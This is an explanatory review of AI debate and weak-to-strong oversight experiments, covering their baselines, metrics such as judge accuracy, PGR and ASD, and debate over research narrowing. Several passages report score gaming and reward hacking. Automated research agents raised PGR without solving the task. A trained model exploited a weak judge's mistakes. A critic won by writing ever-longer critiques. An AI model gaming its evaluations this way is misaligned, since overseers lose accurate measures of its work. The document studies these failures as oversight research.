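To make the debaters more persuasive, the team used a form of best-of-16 sampling that does not require anyone to know the right answer. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the most capable models, wrote 16 versions of an argument. Another copy of the model, without access to the story, estimated how likely each version was to convince a judge, and the highest-rated version was used in the debate.

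Persuasiveness can also be measured without an answer key, because it depends only on which debater the judge picks. The researchers measured it with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). Debaters with equal ratings should each win half, and one with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent. The team rated 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of sampling and revision, in a tournament where each played four opponents. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling was rated 141 points above the plain version of Anthropic's Claude 2.1, so it should win about 69 per cent of debates between them.

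The team recruited 30 people for the human trials and trained them on easier questions, telling them the right answers afterwards. It then kept 21, based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their decisions. It did not select them by accuracy on the hard questions, because it wanted a procedure that needed no answer key for them.

The 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. In static sessions the judge read a finished transcript, while in the others the judge could question the experts between rounds. In static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and a person made the final decision. Debate judges were equally accurate in both versions. This surprised the researchers, who had expected questions to steer the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about.

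### What debate gained over each baseline

The table gives judge accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Naive | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| Human | 60 | 78 | 88 | Not tested |

Human judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% in the naive baseline. Debate therefore gained 28 points over the baseline but only 10 over consultancy, and only those 10 points show the effect of adding an opponent. In their abstract, Khan and colleagues compared debate only with the naive baseline, though they reported the consultancy results in the introduction.

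The choice of baseline also affects how human and model judges compare. Model judges gained 28 points over the naive condition (from 48 to 76), the same as human judges. They gained 22 points over consultancy (from 54 to 76), more than twice the human gain, because consultancy had helped people much more than it had helped the models.

Michael suggested a likely reason, that the model judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose, using invented rates, that it accepted 94 per cent of the correct consultants' answers and 86 per cent of the incorrect ones'. It would then be right in 94 per cent of the first group and 14 per cent of the second, an average of 54 per cent, which is the score the researchers found. Part of debate's 22-point lead may therefore reflect a judge that was unusually bad at consultancy.

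For human judges, the comparison with consultancy is also sounder than the comparison with the naive baseline. The human naive score comes from a separate experiment in January 2024, which used 24 questions, not the 47 in the main test. If those 24 were easier or harder to guess, debate's 28-point gain over the naive score would change. Debate and consultancy used the same 47 questions, and debate's lead was significant in both the static sessions (p = 0.001) and the interactive ones (p = 0.048).

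Khan and colleagues ran another comparison, with results less favourable to debate, in which model debaters supplied only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the dishonest debater more ways to mislead. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in people in 2022. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they considered that format more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models. A sceptic could still reasonably ask for quotations alone as a baseline, and compared with that baseline, including arguments made judges less accurate.

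### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues could now test the earlier prediction about skill. They had copies of each debater argue against each other on 400 new questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Judgements were more accurate when debaters had higher Elo ratings, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

The tournament results suggest why. Debaters won more often when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Among consultants, best-of-N sampling helped more when they defended the wrong answer. The researchers suspected that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, so sampling had more room to improve their defence of false ones.

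Khan and colleagues considered their result weak evidence for the assumption behind the 2018 proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy was less clear when the model that selected the arguments was different from the judge. Human judges did worse with two lower-rated debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, but their results with those two were very similar despite a 139-point difference in rating. This suggests that people and models find different things persuasive.

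Elo ratings do not use an answer key, but this work needed one because only a task with known answers can show that debaters who win more often also make judges more accurate. Michael reported that his group later checked the result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using a better-calibrated judge and a model trained to debate. Debate was the only method in which greater skill significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

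### Later experiments with the same comparison

Other researchers could build on this design because its parts were explicit. Kenton and colleagues based their set-ups and prompts on those of Khan and colleagues wherever possible, then extended them to new tasks.

Michael and colleagues had noted as a limitation that their judges had no strong opinions about the stories, so it was unclear whether debate would help people who had already made up their minds. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. Researchers recruited people who either accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 or doubted it, and collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy. Without the consultancy sessions, readers could have attributed the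 improvement to time spent with any AI adviser.

Explicit baselines are also easier to criticise. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes the naive judge as a weak baseline and notes that earlier teams had turned to consultancy for that reason. But consultancy's accuracy depends on whether the consultant takes a side at random or chooses one, and experimenters have to decide which is more realistic. The paper proposes having a model argue once for the true answer and once for the false one, then measuring how much more reward it receives for the true one. A large positive difference means that the method gives the model a reason to argue for the truth. Unlike judge accuracy, this score does not require a guess about which side the model would take.

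All these debate experiments measure whether the judge becomes more accurate. Michael noted in 2024 that researchers had not yet reached the real goal of using debate to train reliably truthful models.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues needed a score for weak-to-strong training. Their set-up works with any pair of weak and strong models and any task with known answers. Experiments are quick because they involve no human judges.

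They summarised each experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model is 60 per cent accurate, and the large model reaches 81 per cent when trained on weak labels and 90 per cent when trained on correct ones. The gap between 60 and 90 is 30 points, and the large model trained on weak labels closes 21 of them, so PGR is 21/30 = 0.7. A score of 0 means the large model is no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

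The ratio does not show the size of the gap. Scores of 88, 89.4 and 90 per cent also give 0.7, though the large model gained only 1.4 points. When the gap is this small, a slight error in any of the three scores can change PGR greatly.

Khan and colleagues borrowed the measure for debate. They used the naive judge in place of the weak model and a judge with the full story as the ceiling. On 400 questions, debate recovered about 60 per cent of the gap. The scores in the table above give (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63 per cent, for debate and 13 per cent for consultancy. The calculation is less reliable for human judges because the team did not test them with the story. Instead, it cited an accuracy of 89 per cent from QuALITY's creators as a minimum for the ceiling. Debate recovers 97 per cent of the human gap with that ceiling, but would recover 80 per cent if the true ceiling were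 95 per cent.

### Weak-to-strong results by task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train initially as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The first was answering questions with two possible answers, which they converted from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was finding the best first move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and it used OpenAI's private data for training ChatGPT.

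| Task | PGR from training on weak labels alone | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20 per cent, and often over 50 for the largest models | A term that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40 per cent when the models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10 per cent, almost never over 20 | Extra training on the text of the replies |

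Large models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but how much they recovered depended on the task. Results were weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues therefore expected current methods based on human feedback to work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improved the methods.

The best result came from the language datasets. To discourage the large model from copying its supervisor's mistakes, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. The added term slightly reduced performance when the two models were similar in size.

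For chess, they trained a chain of models, each of which labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one. The chain helped because models learned well from slightly smaller models and badly from much smaller ones. It helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the large model on the text of the conversations, without labels for which replies people preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR. No single method worked in all three settings, and a team that had tested only the language datasets might have missed this.

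With correct labels, the researchers could also see when the student began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training, then fell for this reason before it had seen every example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about five percentage points on reward modelling. The researchers called this cheating, since nobody supervising a superhuman model would have the correct labels needed to find the peak.

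The researchers faced a related risk themselves, because they had checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development. To guard against choosing methods that happened to suit the test, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets throughout the project.

Later researchers could use the set-up without OpenAI's models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) applied it to 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the language tasks, to examine whether the similarity of two models predicts how much the stronger one gains. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used the same three training steps and the same formula.

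### Where the weak-to-strong analogy fails

Burns and colleagues named two main differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human writing. Such a model, if trained on human judgements, may reproduce them, mistakes included. The models in the experiments had no comparable practice at imitating smaller models, and the larger ones copied their supervisors' errors less often. Avoiding the supervisor's mistakes may therefore have been easier in the experiments than it will be in practice.

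The second difference is called pretraining leakage. The large models learned from human-written text that probably included questions much like those in the tests, so the weak labels may have needed only to draw out what the models had already learned. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any human text, which could make it harder to draw out.

Both differences could make the results too optimistic. The researchers ran a small test of the second by using AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to label pictures for a newer model that had learned from unlabeled images. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet, so leakage cannot fully explain weak-to-strong generalization, at least for images.

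Burns and colleagues also warned that people may make different kinds of mistakes than small models do, and that nobody knows how developers will build superhuman systems. They had not tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to maximise the score from a weakly supervised reward model, and such a model might then reward the wrong behaviour. They support the case for measurement only up to a point, because for high-stakes uses they wanted researchers to understand when and why the methods work. "We will not get this from strong benchmark performance alone," they wrote.

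### Automated research on a single score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to find ways of raising PGR on a dataset of chatbot replies. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

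Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows how a precise score can help research. Its agents could propose a method, submit its predictions and learn within hours whether it had worked. The team says it chose this problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, but adds that "most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat as this one".

The gains carried over unevenly to other tasks. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system and found no significant improvement. They thought this might be due to the limits of an early trial, but also noted that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

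Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. One found that the most common answer to each mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another, which had to predict whether code was correct, ran the code instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty in alignment research is becoming the design of evaluations that agents can work on without overfitting, rather than thinking up methods.

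### When the baselines appeared

The dates suggest that ICML's reviewers did not prompt the main comparisons. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June 2023, saying they wanted to isolate the effect of an opposing expert. Burns and colleagues defined PGR in a preprint that December. Khan and colleagues began their human trials on November 9, 2023. Their last dated model experiment ended on January 26, 2024, six days before ICML's submission deadline.

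Khan and colleagues also dealt early with an objection that a reviewer might well have raised. Their first human trials did not control transcript length, so debate might have won only because judges had more to read. On December 7 they started a new trial in which consultants could write twice as many words as each debater. They said they did this to rule out that explanation, and did not mention reviewers.

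The researchers may still have had reviewers in mind. Ethan Perez, for example, had already published at NeurIPS and would have known what reviewers tend to ask for. Any influence the conferences had on these experiments probably came through such expectations, which are much harder to document than a request in a review.

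## The view that they narrowed research to questions with known answers

Researchers need an answer key to calculate judge accuracy or the performance gap recovered. The questions for which people most need oversight have none. By expecting such scores, the conferences may have drawn researchers towards experiments that reveal little about those questions. The case for this view has four premises:

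- Reviewers expect a score against known answers and a clear win over a baseline.
- Debate wins clearly when researchers hide a text from the judge.
- Debate does not win clearly when there is only a reasoning gap, meaning that everyone sees the same material but the debaters are better than the judge at working out the answer.
- Researchers who wanted to publish therefore chose hidden texts over reasoning gaps.

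Experiments can test the two premises about when debate wins more easily than the premises about reviewers and motives. Critics of Khan and colleagues' paper complained about its narrow task without blaming reviewers, so the link to the conferences is an inference.

### The dispute over Khan and colleagues' abstract

When Khan and colleagues announced their paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a reader complained that they had overstated their results in the abstract. They wrote that debate "consistently helps" people and models answer questions, without naming the dataset, QuALITY. The reader, who had heard of negative results on other tasks, wanted them to limit the claim to that dataset and to debaters who know more than otherwise similar judges. The reader suggested that a more natural test would use physics questions and a much weaker judge, and compare debate with that judge answering alone.

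Another reader objected to the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Changing "leads" to "led" would have presented the finding as the result of an experiment instead of a general rule, which matters if people working on AI policy read only the title. The critic of the abstract disagreed, saying that titles, unlike abstracts, have little room for qualifications.

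Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, replied that the team had tried to be accurate and brief, had not done well enough, and would revise the abstract. Its wording now differs between versions.

| Subject | Proceedings page | Last version of the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | "lack this information" | "lack this information but are otherwise as capable" |
| The result | "We find that debate consistently helps" | "On the QuALITY comprehension task, we find that debate consistently helps" |

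The last version of the preprint is dated July 25, 2024, during ICML. The forum comment probably prompted both changes, since they closely match what the reader had asked for and Valentine had promised a revision. Nobody outside the review process can say whether ICML's reviewers asked for anything similar.

Despite the revision, the pages that people are most likely to see still have the broader wording. It appears in Khan and colleagues' abstract on the proceedings page, in the summary on the preprint's listing page, and in the abstract on ICML's page for the talk, which carries the best paper label. The title is also unchanged.

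In the paper itself, Khan and colleagues described their results as evidence from one domain, and the critic of the abstract acknowledged that they had discussed this limit. Khan and colleagues used an appendix to describe the tasks on which debate had failed. Readers who wanted to know how often debate works needed that description as much as the main results.

### Why researchers hid the text

Valentine explained that the team had started with tasks in which the debaters and the judge saw the same material. They hoped that hearing a debate would help the judge score higher than it did alone, but it did not. Models weaker than GPT-4 judged debates poorly. When GPT-4 both debated and judged, the transcript mostly distracted the judge on questions it could already answer. On questions it could not answer, the GPT-4 debaters could not argue well either. Valentine did not consider these failures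 strong evidence against debate, because the team had tried for only a few weeks before moving to QuALITY.

Khan and colleagues gave another reason in their appendix. On datasets such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, a debater defending the wrong answer often conceded or admitted an error in its own solution. With a long story, both debaters can find something to quote.

Other researchers had already made the same choice. Michael and colleagues had hidden their stories from judges since February 2023. In an update on its debate research, Anthropic (2023) said it had looked for a task that suited oversight research and chosen QuALITY with a hidden passage. It wanted to know whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for such research. It planned to demonstrate success without training before trying reinforcement learning.

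All these reasons concern what the models of 2023 could do. Pressure from reviewers is not among them, which weakens the premise that researchers hid texts in order to publish. But researchers can narrow a field without such pressure. If a team gives up after a few weeks on the tasks where a method fails and writes mainly about the one where it works, the method will look better in print than it is.

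A narrow first test is also normal in experimental work. Valentine thought hidden information was a good set-up for the models of the time, and said it would count against debate if a GPT-4 judge hearing debates between much stronger models did no better than GPT-4 alone on tasks where the stronger models had a large lead. When the team presented the paper at ICML, the first next step it listed was to replace the gap in information with a gap in capability.

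### Kenton and colleagues' nine tasks

In a study that NeurIPS accepted in 2024, Kenton and colleagues argued that superhuman systems will probably surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so experiments should include those differences as well as unequal access to information. They kept three tasks that hid an article from the judge and added six with no hidden article.

| What the judge sees | Dataset | Questions |
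|---|---|---|
| No article | QuALITY | Long stories, for comparison with earlier work |
| No article | BoolQ | Short articles, which a judge may not need |
| No article | GPQA-extractive | Very hard science questions, with an article that explains the answer |
| Everything | GPQA | Very hard science questions, with no article for anyone |
| Everything | MMLU | College-level questions on many subjects |
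| Everything | TruthfulQA | Questions chosen to tempt models into falsehoods |
| Everything | PrOntoQA | Artificial logic problems |
| Everything | GSM8KQA | School mathematics, with solutions written as code |
| Everything, including images | MMMU | College-level questions with pictures |

For each task, Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions and gave each two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, played the debaters and the consultant. Four models served as judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Debates lasted three rounds, and for each turn Gemini wrote four arguments and picked the most persuasive. The study required about five million calls to language models and used no human judges.

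Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every group of tasks. Whether they were also more accurate than the naive judge depended on the task and the judge.

| Judge | Debate against naive judge, hidden article | Debate against naive judge, no hidden article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
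| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The right-hand column covers the text-only tasks. On the questions with pictures, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and the naive judge did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. For the two informative judges, debate had little or no benefit when no article was hidden from the judge. Even the small benefit is doubtful, because a common correction for multiple comparisons across four judges would require p to be below 0.0125, and the GPT-3.5 result would not pass.

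These results support both premises about when debate wins, at least for 2024 models. They also show that debate's wins were limited when the article was hidden from the judge, because every judge did best when it could read the article.

Debaters' skill also mattered less outside reading tasks. Kenton and colleagues gave five debaters Elo ratings. On tasks where the judge could not see the article, higher-rated debaters led to more accurate judgements, as Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY. On the other text tasks, the debaters' ratings and their effects on accuracy differed less. The researchers thought this might be because a judge who cannot see the article depends more on what the debaters report.

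Several changes to the set-up made little difference, including using one round instead of three and sampling one argument instead of choosing the most persuasive of four. Kenton and colleagues called both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. Extra rounds are supposed to let debaters expose each other's errors, and choosing the most persuasive argument is an easy substitute for training debaters to persuade.

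### Letting the model choose its answer

Most debate researchers assign the answers that models defend, but a developer training a model would usually let it choose. Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it chooses, and open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it chooses and an opponent takes the other side. For this they reused the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini gave when asked directly. Gemini's choice was right on 88 per cent of the questions with a hidden article, 84 per cent of the other text questions and 71 per cent of the questions with pictures.

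In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. On the tasks with a hidden article, this trade-off made open consultancy more accurate overall.

An example with invented rates shows how a less accurate method can catch more errors. Suppose the model chooses correctly on 84 of 100 questions. A consultancy judge who accepts 90 per cent of its choices, whether right or wrong, gets about 77 questions right and catches one or two of the 16 errors. A debate judge who accepts 80 per cent of the right choices and rejects half of the wrong ones gets about 75 right but catches eight errors. Kenton and colleagues thought catching errors was perhaps the most important thing for training, since a judge who approves a wrong answer rewards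 the model for it.

They were cautious about their main positive result. They wrote that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. A clear win over the naive judge would have been strong evidence for debate, but they did not find one across the tasks. They remained hopeful because nobody had trained the debaters to debate or the judges to judge debates, whereas companies routinely tune models to answer questions directly.

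NeurIPS accepted the paper with these mixed results, so its reviewers did not require debate to beat every baseline. This counts against a strict version of the premise about reviewers, but it does not refute a weaker version in which they expect debate to beat at least one. Debate did beat consultancy throughout, and Kenton and colleagues reported that result first in their abstract. A study in which debate beat no baseline might have fared worse. One acceptance also does not show how many teams had mixed results rejected or never submitted them.

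### A replication on school mathematics

Another group made a similar comparison using GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset behind one of Kenton and colleagues' tasks. They generated 100 wrong answers with supporting proofs and paired them with the correct answers. Seven models debated and four judged, ranging from Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each debate had one turn.

Debate only slightly outperformed consultancy and did not consistently beat the naive judge. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate, possibly because winning these debates had little to do with being good at mathematics. For example, the two Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven debaters, and GPT-4o, as a judge, ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first. The group also found some evidence that judges favour debaters from their own model family.

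The replication is weak evidence by itself because it used so few problems and had no second turn. But it agrees with Kenton and colleagues' results for text tasks without a hidden article, and most of its models were different from theirs.

### The case against judge accuracy

All these results are scored by judge accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, the workshop version of *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argued that this is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. Their code is in the same repository as the code for the mathematics replication.

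They gave the example of a method they called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are often right, so the judge is often right too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer for more than 90 per cent of a sample of GSM8K problems. OpenTrust could therefore beat most methods that rely on a weak judge, though it involves no oversight.

Sudhir and colleagues' alternative, the extra reward a model receives for defending the true answer, is the agent score difference (ASD):

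ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one. The two need not add up to one, because they come from separate sessions. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A score of zero means the judge is as likely to believe the model when it lies as when it tells the truth.

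The two measures can disagree. Suppose the model chooses correctly on 90 of 100 questions under OpenTrust. Suppose also that in debates on the same questions, the judge gives one answer a probability of 0.8 each time, and that answer is correct on 80 questions.

| Method | Judge accuracy | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 90 per cent | 0 |
| Debate | 80 per cent | 0.83 |

Under OpenTrust, the judge gives a probability of 1 to whichever answer the model argues for, so ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0. In the debate, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39, on the 80 questions the judge gets right, and −1.39 on the other 20. The average is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39, or about 0.83. The judge is more accurate under OpenTrust, but only debate rewards the model for being honest. If a later model tended to lie, the judge's accuracy under OpenTrust would fall sharply.

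The criticism applies less to debate's own score than to comparisons with other methods. When two copies of a model argue simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is defending the truth, so ASD and the judge's accuracy measure the same thing. For consultancy they differ, because accuracy depends on how often the consultant lies. Sudhir and colleagues thought debate's lead over consultancy meant little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That lead is the result on which Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues agree most clearly.

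In their own experiment, Sudhir and colleagues used 100 GSM8K questions and gave some debaters a calculator that the judge, GPT-4o mini, did not have. Debate had the highest ASD of the methods tested, and consultancy scored below the naive judge. Debate's ASD was also higher with more persuasive debaters, unlike in the mathematics replication. The models, tools and score had all changed, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The researchers described the experiment as small and demonstrative.

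ASD is a better score, but researchers still need to know which answer is true to calculate it. They must also assume that a model told to lie behaves like one that lies without being told to. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledged that a method might do well on their benchmark only because the questions have known answers.

### Debates with nothing hidden from the judge

Some researchers kept using reading tasks. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on one for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), the judge still never saw the passage under debate. Others changed the task, the judge or the baseline, as researchers testing debate on COVID-19 claims had done earlier.

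*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and showed the judge the problem and a proposed solution. A stronger model wrote and defended the solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. In the baseline, the model defended its solution without a critic. No model had to argue for an answer it would otherwise reject, which removes the weakness that Kenton and colleagues had seen in consultancy.

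They also replaced accuracy with macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". A verdict's F1 score is high only if the judge is usually right when giving that verdict and gives it to most of the solutions that deserve it. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 70 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of a debater and a judge, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no significant difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The researchers cautioned that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They later added a mathematics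 test in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and reported that debate helps once the judge is capable enough.

A reasoning gap can therefore produce clear wins for debate, at least with the models of 2026. This contradicts any general claim that debate needs a hidden text, but it fits the view that earlier models were too weak for the test.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between the two statements in a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The first choice served as a baseline, and a separate group used consultancy instead of debate.

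People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate (p = 0.028), but fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, after consultancy. The debate group started below chance, so guessing again at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50 per cent, less than eight points below its final score. When the researchers had not planted any beliefs in the models, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a change that was not quite significant.

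NeurIPS accepted this study for 2026. The researchers wrote their own questions instead of using a standard benchmark, and reported that debate did not reliably help model judges. They also found that debate helped human judges, which may have made acceptance more likely. Like the acceptance of Kenton and colleagues' paper, this shows that papers with mixed results can be accepted, but not that wholly negative ones can.

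*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a more cooperative method in which two consultants settle their disagreements step by step. With one pair of consultants, the cooperative method beat debate by an average of 6.3 per cent when the judge was weakest, but debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent with two stronger judges. Comparing debate only with consultancy would not have revealed this.

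### The answer key in training experiments

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) later tested debate as a training method. A weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to competition mathematics problems, and its verdicts served as the reward. The team used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. In the baseline, the stronger model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

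Adding a critic largely prevented it. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without, and held up through further training. Rewarding the model directly for correct answers produced a peak of 77.3 per cent, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

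By 2026, researchers had thus removed the hidden text, but each of these three studies still depended on known answers.

| Study | Questions | Source of the known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Programs and logic puzzles | Software tests and target solutions |
| Carro and colleagues | Claims about science and technology | Statements the researchers wrote |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Reference answers |

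This supports a modest version of the narrowing view, in which the lasting restriction is the need for known answers. That need seems to come more from measuring results than from publishing them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the training paper, explained that they studied mathematics largely because they could check the results against answers kept out of training. They would have needed a check of this kind even if they had never planned to submit the work to a conference.

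The restriction becomes a bigger problem as models improve. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were either too easy for current models or full of labelling errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues described a similar problem in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, whose model had nearly mastered its mathematics dataset before training began. They thought this was why Wells and colleagues had weakened the model by cutting its reasoning short. Researchers who use only questions with known answers may have to choose between a shrinking set of hard problems and deliberately weakened debaters.

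Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to extend debate to what they call fuzzy tasks, such as open-ended research and judging the quality of writing, whose results software cannot check. They suggest training with small models and using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, in place of the answer key. Researchers could then measure progress on questions without known answers, but any mistake shared by the debaters and the more powerful model would count as a success.

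## The view that model ability and laboratories set the agenda, not reviewers

Researchers who hid stories from their judges said they did so because of what their models could do. According to a third view, this explanation is correct, and experimenters worked on tasks that the models of the day could handle. On this view, the companies and funders that supplied models and money also influenced which subjects the experimenters studied.

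The history of debate experiments largely fits this view. In 2018, Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but language models were too weak, Quanta Magazine reported, so they used a toy experiment. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues paid people to write the arguments. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when human experts argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate between models only after GPT-4-Turbo became available.

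### The tasks Khan and colleagues dropped

In an appendix of advice to other researchers, Khan and colleagues described three set-ups they had tried.

| Set-up | Debaters and judge | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | The same model with the same information | The model answering alone | Debate usually lowered accuracy |
| Capability gap | GPT-4 debaters and a Claude 2 judge with the same information | The judge answering alone | No improvement |
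| Information gap | Debaters can read a story that the judge cannot | Consultancy | Debate helped |

They tested the symmetric set-up on ten public benchmarks. On all but TruthfulQA, debate scored below the best result from simpler methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step. GPT-4 could already answer over 70 per cent of the questions in these datasets without help, so the team suspected that debate had too little room to improve its score. They then tried the science questions in GPQA, on which GPT-4 scored below 40 per cent, but the debaters did not know enough to argue persuasively.

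In the capability-gap set-up, reading GPT-4's arguments did not improve Claude 2's performance on tasks such as MMLU. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments, and their later results on hidden stories support this. Valentine noted that debate far outperformed the baselines with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, helped only slightly with Claude 2.1, and gave no clear signal with GPT-3.5.

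Hiding the story therefore let the team use its best model as the judge, because even a very capable judge cannot answer questions about a story it has not read. Testing a capability gap required a competent judge and clearly better debaters, but in 2023 GPT-4 was roughly the minimum for a competent judge and also among the best debaters available.

Another obstacle was that debaters tended to concede when they had to defend wrong answers. Khan and colleagues attributed this to training with human feedback, which encourages honesty. Rewriting the instructions did not solve the problem, and one small change to the consultant's instructions caused concessions on an extra 3 per cent of questions. Concessions make debate look better than it is, because the judge can easily choose correctly when one side gives up. The team tried to prevent them anyway, which suggests that it was not simply pursuing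 the highest score.

Khan and colleagues thought that models trained only to be helpful would argue for false answers more readily, but they would have needed a developer to supply such a model. They also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on transcripts of human debates. Because GPT-3.5-Turbo could not read a whole QuALITY story at once, they shortened the stories for training and tested it on magazine articles. The trained model debated better than the original but worse than Claude 2.0.

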